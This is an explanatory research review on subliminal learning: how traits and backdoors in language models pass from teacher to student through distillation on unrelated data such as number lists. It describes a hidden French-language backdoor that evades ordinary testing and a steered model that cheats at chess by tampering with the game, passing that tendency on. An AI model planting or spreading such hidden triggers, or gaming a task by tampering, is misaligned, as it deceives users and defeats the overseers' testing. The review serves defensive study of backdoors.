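The same fraction determines how much of a backdoor a clean teacher can remove. Suppose the compromised-start student at $(0,4)$ learns from the clean base model instead. With $a = (1,1)$, it ends at $(-2,2)$ and loses half of the backdoor. With $a = (1,0.1)$, it loses 1%, and with $a = (1,0)$, it loses nothing because the two models already agree on the clean input. A backdoor that hardly affects clean outputs is therefore unlikely to spread to a shared-base student, but also hard to remove from a compromised-start student.

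*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) proved a more general version for linear classifiers with many weights and inputs. If a student starts at zero and has fewer training inputs than weights, it learns the projection of the teacher's weights onto the space those inputs span. If it has at least as many inputs as weights, it recovers the teacher's weights exactly, which would include any backdoor. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to any starting point. The student's final weights equal its starting weights plus the projection, onto that same space, of the difference between the teacher's weights and the starting weights. Training therefore never changes the student's weights in directions outside that space.

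Real backdoors often resemble the case $a = (1,0)$. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which the gradients of the backdoor and of the ordinary task are roughly at right angles. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* derives a matching condition for removal, under which retraining must push along the directions that the backdoor uses and leave those of the ordinary task alone. Training on clean examples does nearly the opposite, pushing mostly along the ordinary task's directions and very little along the backdoor's.

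Backdoors that overlap more with the ordinary task are not easier to remove in practice. The example assumes a perfectly clean teacher, which a defender doesn't have. Training on labelled clean inputs does little to correct a model that already answers them correctly. Defences that look for separate backdoor neurons also do worse when the backdoor and the ordinary task share neurons.

### What the example leaves out

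The example makes unrelated students look safer than they are. If the student starts at $(-6,0)$ instead of $(6,0)$, it ends at $(-1,5)$, with a trigger output even higher than the teacher's. The trigger outputs from these two starts average 2, the same as the shared-base student's output. So in a linear model, an unrelated start makes the trigger output unpredictable but does not lower it on average.

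In the example, the second weight always controls the response to the trigger, but weights in real networks have no fixed meaning. If two networks start from different random weights, neurons in the same position usually have different functions, so a change that creates a trigger detector in one network would have an unrelated effect in the other.

Real networks are also nonlinear. A neuron may be completely inactive on clean inputs and respond only to the trigger, and the directions in which training can move the weights change as the weights change. Finally, the trigger changes the predicted class only if the network's response to it passes a threshold. A student that inherits 1% of the teacher's trigger response will probably still classify every triggered image correctly, for an attack success rate of zero.

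### The theorem on shared starting points

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named subliminal learning in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They also proved a theorem that extends the shared-base case to nonlinear networks. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Through Noise* that the theorem concerns a student that has the teacher's initial weights and takes one gradient step toward the teacher's outputs on any inputs. The dot product of that step with the teacher's change in weights is never negative, so the student moves toward the teacher or at right angles to the teacher's change.

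The derivation is short if the student minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

1. Teacher and student both start at $\theta_0$. Fine-tuning moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small.
2. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on input $x$ with respect to the weights, calculated at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately $J(x)\Delta$.
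3. The student's first step, with learning rate $\eta$, is $\delta = \eta F\Delta$, where $F = \mathbb{E}_x[J(x)^\top J(x)]$ is an average over the transfer set.
4. Its dot product with the teacher's change is

$$\delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\Delta^\top F\Delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|J(x)\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The result is zero only if, to this approximation, fine-tuning left the teacher's outputs unchanged on every input in the transfer set. In the two-weight example, this happens when $a = (1,0)$. Matching probabilities instead of raw outputs changes $F$ but not the conclusion.

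If the teacher's change was one small gradient step on some loss $L$, then $\Delta = -\varepsilon\nabla L$, and the student's step also lowers $L$ or leaves it unchanged. The student can therefore get better at what the teacher was trained to do, even if the transfer set is unrelated to that task.

Both assumptions are necessary. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the gap between their outputs mostly reflects that difference and not the teacher's fine-tuning. If the weight changes are large, $J(x)\Delta$ no longer approximates this gap.

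The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the student acquires any particular behaviour, because an attacker's training loss has one term for clean behaviour and one for the backdoor, and the theorem covers only their sum. Suppose fine-tuning moves the two-weight teacher to $(-5,4)$, so that it learns something else along with the backdoor. With $a = (1,1)$, the teacher's clean output is –1, and the shared-base student ends at $(-0.5,-0.5)$. The student's distance from the teacher falls slightly, from 6.40 to 6.36, as the theorem requires, but its trigger output moves to –0.5, away from the teacher's 4.

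### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Their network has ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs that represent nothing. The teacher trains only on the digit outputs, but its auxiliary outputs also change because they depend on the same hidden layers.

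A student with the teacher's initial weights then learns to match the three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. It never trains on a digit, a label or the teacher's score for a digit. It still classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, used a network with one hidden layer and changed one condition at a time:

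| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Teacher's initial weights | 75.16% |
| Different initial weights | 9.52% |
| No distillation | 8.37% |
| Teacher's initial weights, only the auxiliary output layer trained | 8.37% |
| Teacher's initial weights, only the hidden layer trained | 73.11% |

The last two rows show that the knowledge travels through the hidden layer that both sets of outputs share.

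The theorem covers a single step, but training takes hundreds. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared two gradients throughout training: the gradient of the student's imitation loss and the gradient of its error on real digits. The gradients pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of the steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When the researchers removed the part of each imitation gradient that also improved digit classification, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student matched the auxiliary outputs just as well as before. This is strong evidence that the tiny shared component causes the effect and that the student doesn't need it to imitate its teacher.

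This intervention requires the gradient for the unwanted behaviour, so a defender can't use it against an unknown backdoor. Kitkana and Arora also tried penalizing the student early in training for departing from the base model's outputs, which doesn't require that gradient, but accuracy fell only to 49.0%.

In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) used the theorem to predict how much a student would learn in a similar digit experiment. Before training the student, Madl calculated the cosine between its first update, $F\Delta$, and the teacher's change, $\Delta$. The rank correlation between this cosine and the amount of transfer was about 0.95. In the two-weight example, this cosine is $\cos\varphi$, the square root of the inherited share.

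### Preferences in lists of numbers

In their best-known language-model experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait. A student fine-tuned on the remaining lists also came to prefer owls, if it shared the teacher's base model. The preference did not transfer from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to a Qwen model. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning.

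Li, Ying and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student of a cat-preferring teacher named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a student of an unbiased teacher. In a separate comparison, the effect varied with the training prompts. The preference appeared in 90.8% of answers after training on random numbers, 63.1% after random gibberish and 34.3% after medical questions. They argue that unstructured inputs activate more of the network's features, which corresponds to a wider choice of $a$ in the two-weight example. If this also holds for backdoors, distilling on ordinary task data is less risky than distilling on random text.

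Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a student picks up a teacher's letter-counting skill when the two share a base model and when they don't. Their teacher learned to count letters and then answered unrelated instructions. A student from the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% on letter counting after training on those answers, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. A student built on a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, and its control scored 9.3%. Nemotron reached 80.9% when it trained on letter counting directly, so it was able to learn the skill.

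### Does the effect depend on how the student trains?

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found no transfer of preferences in three language models under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer was usually absent under full fine-tuning, but that LoRA or a penalty on large changes could make it strong. This is surprising because one might expect constraints on the student to limit side effects.

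A constraint can have this result because it removes some of the ways to match the teacher, and the only way left may be the attacker's change. In the two-weight example with $a = (1,0.1)$, a shared-base student that can change both weights inherits about 1% of the backdoor. If it can change only the second weight, it has to move to $(0,4)$ to match the teacher's clean output, and it inherits the whole backdoor. If it can change only the first, it inherits none of the backdoor.

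However, full fine-tuning does not reliably prevent transfer. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, transferred preferences without LoRA by using a teacher with a stronger bias. The forum post *subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports that, with a tuned learning rate and enough data, full fine-tuning and every size of LoRA transferred a preference for owls. The earlier failures therefore seem to come more from particular training settings than from a general limit.

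### Four explanations for language models

The theorem explains why a shared initialization can help a trait transfer, but not which features of a list of numbers transmit a preference for owls. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some of which address different questions.

**Divergence tokens.** One early proposal was that certain number tokens are entangled with certain animals, so that raising the probability of "087" also raises that of "owl". *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) tested this. According to Blank and colleagues' summary, subliminal learning persisted when training used only tokens that were not entangled. Schrodi and colleagues found the signal in divergence tokens, positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. For example, an owl-loving and a cat-loving teacher might both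 write a comma after a number but then continue with different numbers. Only the number after the comma would then carry information about which teacher the student has. According to Brockers and colleagues, divergence tokens make up around 5% of the tokens. This finding doesn't explain how training on a number changes the student's opinion about animals.

Blank and colleagues propose a mechanism for the transfer based on steering vectors, which are fixed sets of values added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They calculated the average shift that the instruction to love an animal causes in the teacher's activations, and found that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. Removing this shift from the teacher while the teacher generated the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the corresponding shift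 in the trained student removed more than half of its preference for the animal.

This explanation predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, preferences transferred more strongly when the vector alone could produce them (a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen), and the four preferences that the vector could not produce at all did not transfer. The explanation also shows why the base model matters. The same vector affects both opinions about animals and the choice of numbers, but its effect on numbers is an accident of that particular model, so a different model can't recover the vector from those numbers.

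A single vector doesn't fully explain what the student learns, though. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, and a student picked up part of this skill through unrelated text. A steering vector trained directly on the task explained 39% of the variation on ordinary test inputs, and the student explained 38%. On inputs halfway between the training values, the vector's figure fell to 11%, while the student's fell only to 29%.

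**Compatible output layers.** Brockers and colleagues returned to the digit experiment and randomized different parts of the student. Transfer survived new random hidden layers if there were enough auxiliary outputs, but not a new digit output layer. To see why, write the hidden layers' result as $z$ and the two output layers as $\Omega_A$ (auxiliary) and $\Omega_C$ (digits). A student that matches the auxiliary outputs has

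$$\Omega_A z_{\text{student}} = \Omega_A z_{\text{teacher}}$$

If $\Omega_A$ has as many independent rows as $z$ has entries, the only solution is $z_{\text{student}} = z_{\text{teacher}}$. The shared layer $\Omega_C$ then maps both to the same digit. In practice, fewer auxiliary outputs are enough because the student sees many noise images.

This appears to contradict Li, Ying and colleagues, who say a shared initialization is strictly required. But their student with different initial weights would also have had a different output layer, so its failure is consistent with both views.

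A language model computes the probabilities of all tokens with a single output layer. Brockers and colleagues expect the tokens in the transfer set to act as the auxiliary outputs and the tokens that express the trait to act as the digit outputs, but they have not tested this. Madl's experiments provide some support. When the training loss excluded the name of a company that the teacher favoured, the student's probability for that name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its original value. The signal travelled through tokens with similar weights in the output layer and did not depend on a shared initialization.

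In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) compare the teacher to a random network. In their view, an instruction about owls changes the numbers through meaningless connections in the weights, and a student with the same connections can trace the numbers back to owls. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. Noise should have weakened the signal if meaningful associations carried it.

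Hadley and Gultepe also disagree with Blank and colleagues about steering vectors. Hadley and Gultepe found that students acquired the teacher's bias whether it came from a steering vector or an instruction, but copied a vector only in the first case. The two groups used different models and measurements, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that similar traits leave similar traces, which would not happen if the connections were entirely arbitrary. They measured how much each student's probability rose for each of 30 traits, such as colours or cities. In 75.3% of 900 cases, another trait, often a related one, gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 12 experiments with a Qwen model, transfer between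 two traits correlated with the similarity of their effects on the teacher's outputs, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.72. The effect of adding the teacher's steering vector predicted transfer better in all 12, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81. These results favour the steering-vector explanation, although noise in the weights may still strengthen the signal.

### What the explanations imply for a backdoor

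A teacher's preference for owls can influence everything it writes, but a backdoor normally stays inactive on the transfer set because the trigger is absent. Most of these explanations were developed for preferences, so the table's implications for backdoors are inferences.

| Explanation | Implication for a rare, conditional behaviour |
|---|---|
| Shared-start theorem | A shared-base student may acquire it if the attacker's fine-tuning changed the teacher's outputs on clean inputs, but the theorem guarantees nothing about the trigger |
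| Divergence tokens | Sampled text transmits little if the backdoored teacher and a clean one would write the same tokens |
| Steering vectors | Transfer requires a fixed shift in activations that is present on clean prompts and produces the behaviour only with the trigger |
| Compatible output layers | A student with new hidden layers acquires it only if the transfer set leads those layers to reproduce the trigger detector |
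| Arbitrary connections | Transfer requires the same base model, and its strength is hard to predict from the nature of the backdoor |

All five imply that a backdoor with no effect on the teacher's clean outputs won't reach a student through those outputs. They differ on how small an effect is enough to transfer the backdoor and what form that effect must take. If the divergence-token explanation is right, logit distillation should be riskier than sequence distillation because it gives the student more information. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with the random neural network, a student trained on the teacher's probabilities learned part of the skill, while one trained on sampled text learned only the format of the answers.

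A fixed vector can produce a conditional behaviour even though it is the same with and without the trigger. Later layers respond to it nonlinearly, so it can push a model over a threshold on some prompts and not on others. Dubiński and colleagues used a steering vector to create one of their backdoored teachers, and its backdoor partly transferred.

Even an ordinary subliminal preference can depend on context. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) examined students trained with a system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) that contained the name "Qwen". The students showed the animal preference when the learned change was active only at that name, in the first half of the layers, and lost it when the change was active everywhere except there. The name was in effect acting as a trigger, although nobody had planted one.

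Madl tested a conditional behaviour more directly, using a teacher that tended to agree with users' false statements. The training loss excluded the words that express agreement or correction, but the student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency. Unlike the preference for a company, this behaviour passed to the student mainly through the network's internal layers, and none of Madl's four checks detected it. However, the transfer set contained the false statements, so this is like distilling a backdoor on triggered inputs with the attacker's answer excluded from the loss.

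In the digit experiment, the student's digit layer never trains, so it has to match the teacher's from the start. In ordinary distillation of an image classifier, a fresh student trains on the class scores themselves and can learn a compatible output layer from clean images, but it lacks a hidden detector for the trigger. If the output-layer explanation is right, a fresh student's success in removing the backdoor depends on clean images not specifying that detector. This would also explain why Xu and colleagues' clone acquired part of the backdoor when it matched all neurons equally.

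## Can a clean copy of the teacher's base model acquire the backdoor?

Developers rarely distil a language model into random weights, because that would require repeating pretraining. They start the student from a pretrained model, often the same base model as the teacher. A student that shares the teacher's base has no backdoor at the start, and a clean transfer set contains no examples of the backdoor behaviour. Experiments in 2026 found that such a student can still acquire the backdoor, although so far only under conditions that favour transfer.

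### Why teacher and student often share a base

To make several recent language models, developers trained copies of one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) into specialists in areas such as mathematics or coding, then distilled the specialists into a single model. In *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small language models, the specialists and the student all start from the same general instruction-tuned model. *Motif 3* (2026) does this with seven specialists. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) uses two, and first fine-tunes the student briefly on their answers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) gives a general recipe in which every specialist branches from the student's own checkpoint, and *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) notes that teachers in such pipelines are often branches of one checkpoint.

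These pipelines use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a response and the teacher gives guidance throughout, so the student also gets help in situations that only its own mistakes would lead to (*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the student with more than ten teachers on the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Motif 3 and Intern-S2-Preview use only the teacher's probability for the token the student chose. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that specialists with a shared base may not need this training, because matching a linear layer to several teachers is a least-squares problem with an exact solution.

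If poisoned data gave one specialist a backdoor, the merged model would be a student with the same base model as its backdoored teacher. A defender might also create this situation on purpose. If they suspect that a fine-tuned version of a public model has a backdoor, they can download the original again and distil the suspect model into it, which takes far less compute than training a student from scratch.

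### A backdoor carried by lists of numbers

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a student that starts as a clean copy of the teacher's base model can acquire a backdoor. Their teacher was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3.5-9B that answers in French when a question contains a female name and in English otherwise. They trained it on 226 questions with female names and French answers, 226 with male names and English answers, and 2,057 with no name and English answers.

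The teacher then continued lists of numbers, which contain neither names nor French. From its answers to 200,000 prompts, Dubiński and colleagues removed those that the original model would have produced identically. They scored each remaining answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by how much more likely it was under the teacher than under the original model:

$$s(x,y) = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

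An answer that is equally likely under both models scores 0, and one that is four times as likely under the teacher scores about 1.39. The highest-scoring half, about 90,000 answers, was kept.

The student started as the original Qwen3.5-9B and was trained for 16 passes over this data to match the teacher's probabilities. The loss covered only the 29 tokens that occur in valid number lists, so it excluded the teacher's probabilities for French words. Dubiński and colleagues ran the experiment three times, each with a new teacher, and tested every student on 400 questions per condition. The table shows the share of answers in French.

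| | Female names from the teacher's training | New female names | New question template | Male name or no name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 15.0% | 11.8% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Student 2 | 16.8% | 12.2% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| Student 3 | 38.8% | 36.8% | 28.2% | 0.0% |
| Mean of the students | 23.5% | 20.2% | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| Mean of the teachers | 95.5% | 95.1% | – | 0.0% |

The students learned a rule about female names in general, since names the teacher had never trained on triggered the backdoor almost as well as those it had. They also behaved normally when a question contained no female name, so a tester who asked thousands of such questions would have found nothing wrong.

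The mean of 23.5% depends heavily on the third student, but a second measurement varies less between students. Dubiński and colleagues calculated how much more likely each model was to answer in French than in English, on a logarithmic scale, and compared questions with female names to questions with male names. The difference averaged 42.1 for the teachers and 12.0 for the students. The three students' differences were 10.0, 10.5 and 15.6, so by this measure each acquired between a quarter and a third of its teacher's backdoor.

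The French rates are further apart because a model answers in French only when French becomes more likely than English. In some other training configurations, the difference between female and male names grew but no student answered in French. A backdoor can therefore be partly transferred even when the attack success rate is zero, and further training might strengthen it enough to change the student's answers.

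### How much the result depends on the setup

Selecting the most characteristic answers probably strengthened the transfer. Neither a defender nor a developer who merges specialists would have a reason to do this, but an attacker might, because the selected data still look like ordinary lists of numbers.

The student's adapter mattered even more. Dubiński and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters instead of the full weights. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. In the main experiment, the teacher and student both had rank-8 adapters in the attention layers only. When both had rank-8 adapters on all layers, students answered in French at most 1.0% of the time. With rank 1 on all layers, the rate was 3.5%. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not normally restrict training to the attention layers.

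Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with one teacher and a wide range of student adapters. The backdoor transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 and became weaker from rank 32 upward. When they trained all the weights, or all the attention weights, it did not transfer at any learning rate, even though these students matched the teacher's number probabilities as closely as the others. A student with more trainable weights seems able to imitate the teacher without acquiring the backdoor, as in the two-weight example.

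That is encouraging for a defender who uses full fine-tuning, but the backdoor may have failed to transfer because there was too little data. In the same paper, a fully fine-tuned student of a cat-loving teacher showed almost no preference for cats after training on 25,800 number lists and a strong one after 500,000. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect as adding new examples. The fully fine-tuned students in the backdoor experiment saw only about 90,000 different lists, and Feng and colleagues ran that condition with a single seed.

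Most people who distil a model through an API get only its text, without probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues tested this case by training a student on 4.5 million number lists from a different teacher, which had a steering vector instead of an adapter. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. The share of questions with female names that it answered in French reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the last checkpoint. It never answered in French when a question had no female name.

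The dataset was 50 times larger than the one for logit distillation, but the student trained on it processed only about three times as many examples if it saw each list once. The logit-distilled students went through their 90,000 lists 16 times, for a total of about 1.4 million examples. The two experiments also differed in the teacher, the student's adapter and how the data was selected, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the probabilities.

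### When the behaviour transfers without its trigger

An earlier, more informal experiment, described in a forum post, had a different result. Two researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to talk about owls whenever a prompt began with the word "mango". This model, the teacher, then answered ordinary instructions without the trigger, and the researchers removed every answer that mentioned mangos, owls or related words such as "nocturnal". They trained four copies of the original Llama on the remaining answers.

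These students learned to favour owls, but the behaviour no longer depended on the trigger word "mango". When asked for their favourite animal, they named owls more often than control students did, but "mango" did not increase the rate and, if anything, lowered it.

This may have happened because the teacher's backdoor was not well hidden. The filter removed 3–5% of the teacher's answers, compared with 1–2% for a control teacher, and several of the removed answers mentioned owls even though the trigger was absent. A teacher that always slightly favours owls can pass on an ordinary preference for them, which the student can acquire without learning the trigger. By contrast, Dubiński and colleagues' teacher had trained on thousands of questions that required an English answer, and it never answered in French when no female name was present.

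A defender would notice a student that talks about owls all the time in ordinary testing, and the forum researchers suggested using this effect to detect backdoors whose triggers are unknown. Their method would miss a backdoor like the French one, because without the trigger the student shows no more sign of it than the teacher does.

### Cheating at chess

Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether a tendency to cheat can transfer. In the *ctfish* benchmark, a language model plays a chess engine that it can beat only by tampering with the game, for instance by changing the stored position of the pieces. The researchers searched for a steering vector that made Qwen3.6-27B cheat, testing random changes and favouring those that led to more wins and more serious hacking. With the final vector, the teacher tried to hack in nearly every game and won 90.6% of them.

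The steered teacher then wrote 100,000 number lists. Three students that started from the original model learned to match the teacher's probabilities on these lists, then played 64 games each.

| Model | Share of games with hacking |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.9% |
| Students of the steered teacher | 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% |
| Students of an unsteered or randomly steered teacher | At most 7.3% |

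The students of the cheating teacher won 43.2% of their games. The controls rule out the possibility that training on numbers, or on the output of any disturbed model, is enough to make a model cheat.

The chess cheating is not a backdoor, because the original model already cheated occasionally and nothing in the prompt acts as a trigger. The steering vector was also active while the teacher wrote the numbers, whereas a backdoor is normally inactive on clean inputs. Both differences should make transfer easier. The chess students used rank-32 adapters on all layers, and a French-backdoor student with the same kind of adapter answered in French less than 1% of the time. Strengthening an existing tendency may require a smaller change than adding a new rule with its own condition.

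### Does the student need the teacher's base model?

If this kind of transfer requires a shared base, a defender can avoid it by choosing a student from another family. Cloud and colleagues' theorem gives this idea some support, because it assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. Dubiński and colleagues' letter-counting experiment also gives it some support, because the skill passed to a Qwen student, which reached 59.8% accuracy in the best setup, but not to Nemotron. However, Qwen and Nemotron differ in almost everything, including pretraining data, so we can't tell from this failure which difference matters.

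In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo varied these properties separately. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly documented language models that include versions with different random initial weights or different pretraining data. Most of their experiments used Pythia models with 160 million parameters. They fine-tuned a teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained students on 10,000 of the lists. They measured transfer by comparing the probability the student gave the animal's name with the probability given by a control student trained on lists from the unbiased model.

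Tang and colleagues checked the public Pythia models before relying on them. Three versions that should have differed from the original only in their initial weights had been reset to the original's weights after the first training step, so they pretrained their own replacements.

Whether a preference transferred between different models depended heavily on the training settings, and most settings produced little or no transfer. An average would have hidden the cases that worked, so Tang and colleagues counted exceedances instead. A student is an exceedance if its probability for the animal is higher than that of every control student for the same animal and pair of models, whatever settings the controls used.

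In an invented example, 300 students and 30 controls share a pair of models, and the highest probability among the controls is 2%. If 48 students are above 2%, there are 48 exceedances, or 16%. If the teacher's preference had no effect, a student would still exceed all 30 controls about once in 31 cases, which gives about 10 exceedances by chance. To test whether the real counts were too high for chance, Tang and colleagues randomly reassigned the control label 20,000 times and counted again each time.

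Their main results are below. The rises are in percentage points over the matched control.

| What teacher and student share | Exceedances | Median rise among exceedances | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | | |
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
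| **OLMo** | | | |
| Everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Initial weights, but not pretraining corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining corpus, but not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Neither | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Other pairs** | | | |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row had far more exceedances than chance would produce. Pythia models that shared neither property had 5,010, while 95% of the random reassignments gave no more than 586. So none of the properties is necessary for a preference to transfer.

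Sharing the whole model still makes a very large difference. The medians understate it because they exclude students that were not exceedances, which make up only 3% of students in the same-model row but 81% in the row for Pythia models that share neither property. A median rise of 0.8 points is more substantial than it looks, since the original 160-million-parameter models gave these animals probabilities of only 0.1% to 1.2%. Even so, most students in that row acquired no preference distinguishable from chance.

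### Two meanings of "same initialization"

The results do not contradict the theorem. It concerns the weights just before fine-tuning, which for a language model are the pretrained weights. The Pythia models in the row with shared initial weights but different data order had the same random weights before pretraining and different weights afterwards, so the theorem does not cover them. It also gives only a sufficient condition for a student to move toward its teacher, which does not rule out other ways for that to happen.

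The pretrained weights seem to matter much more than the random initial weights. When the trait was a preference for dogs, same-model students gained on average 38 percentage points more than students that shared only the teacher's random initial weights. Those students gained about 7 points more than students that shared neither the initial weights nor the data order. In OLMo, sharing the random initial weights made no detectable difference.

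Tang and colleagues also repeated Pythia-160M's pretraining with the same initial weights, data order and software, but on 8 processors instead of 32. Small rounding differences accumulated during training and gave the copy different final weights. Transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models trained on their data in different orders. If this result also holds for backdoors and larger models, a defender might get much of the benefit of avoiding a shared base by using a close relative of the teacher's base model.

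Larger models show a similar gap. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats. The Qwen students named cats as their favourite animal in 57–80% of answers, and the Llama students did so in only a few percent. Before training, Llama never named cats in 1,000 answers, so its small increase is probably real.

Hadley and Gultepe's explanation does not easily account for weak transfer between separately pretrained models, because such models should not share the meaningless connections that supposedly carry the signal. Blank and colleagues' findings are more compatible with weak transfer. They found that adding a model's own steering vector made its biased outputs easier to predict, and that this worked less reliably between models. If only part of the vector's effect is shared between models, a different model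 would receive a weaker version of the trait.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The advantage of a shared base disappeared when Tang and colleagues switched to on-policy distillation. They gave the teacher its preference more indirectly, by training it on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned in passing how popular an animal was. The student then continued excerpts from ordinary documents and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every token. A filter excluded continuations that mentioned animals.

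All the students of Pythia-160M teachers gained more of the preference than their controls, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. The researchers then tried a preference for bears on 30 pairs of models that differed in size or family, and it transferred clearly in 26. In 13 pairs, the student gained more from the teacher with a different base than from a teacher with its own base, and in 5 of those 13, the teacher with the different base had the weaker preference.

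This is weaker evidence against the need for a shared base than it looks, because the student could learn about bears directly from the teacher's probabilities. Although the text never mentioned bears, the teacher assigned a probability to the word "bear" at every position, and fine-tuning had raised that probability. Words related to the target animal were among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the original model. A student from any model family can learn from these probabilities if its tokenizer is compatible.

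To test how much the direct route mattered, Tang and colleagues removed 43 tokens for animal names from the loss, in a version of the experiment that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. Transfer fell sharply. Some remained when the teacher and student were the same model, but almost none remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. So transfer between different models came mostly from the animal names, while transfer through the remaining tokens still benefited from a shared base. The test covered only a few pairs of models, and some of the remaining tokens may have been related to bears.

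A backdoor could transfer by the direct route if it slightly raised the probability of the planted answer on clean inputs. For example, a teacher that refuses after a trigger might become a little more likely to begin any answer with "Sorry". Using only the probability of the chosen token, as in Motif 3, would not prevent this, because that signal is noisier than the full comparison of probabilities but equals it when averaged over the tokens the student might choose. The French experiment excluded the direct route because its loss covered only number tokens. That makes it better evidence for a hidden channel, but it also means that ordinary logit distillation could transfer more of a backdoor than the experiment suggests.

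### Why one clean student proves little

Even if a defender distils a suspect model into one student and finds no backdoor, the teacher might still pass one to a different student. Tang and colleagues' experiments on partly trained models suggest this possibility. They distilled between checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one develop at different times. With on-policy distillation, teachers made from a checkpoint at 2,000 training steps passed their preference to students from much later checkpoints. Teachers made from the later checkpoints had stronger preferences but passed almost nothing to a student from step 2,000.

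For number lists, the amount of transfer between two checkpoints was close to a product:

$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\, b_s$$

Here $a_t$ measures how well checkpoint $t$ works as a teacher, and $b_s$ measures how well checkpoint $s$ works as a student. This formula explained 85–97% of the variation within each of 13 sets of Pythia checkpoints. If $a_t$ is 0.8 and $b_s$ is 0.05, the transfer is 0.04. The same teacher would produce a transfer of 0.4 in a student with a $b_s$ of 0.5. A weak result with one student may therefore be due to the student rather than the teacher.

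The strength of a teacher's preference doesn't reliably predict how much of it the student will acquire. Two groups of teachers had nearly the same preference for bears, but the group trained on documents that mentioned bears near the beginning passed on much less of it than the group trained on documents that mentioned them near the end. If backdoors behave in the same way, a defender can't use the teacher's attack success rate to estimate the risk to the student.

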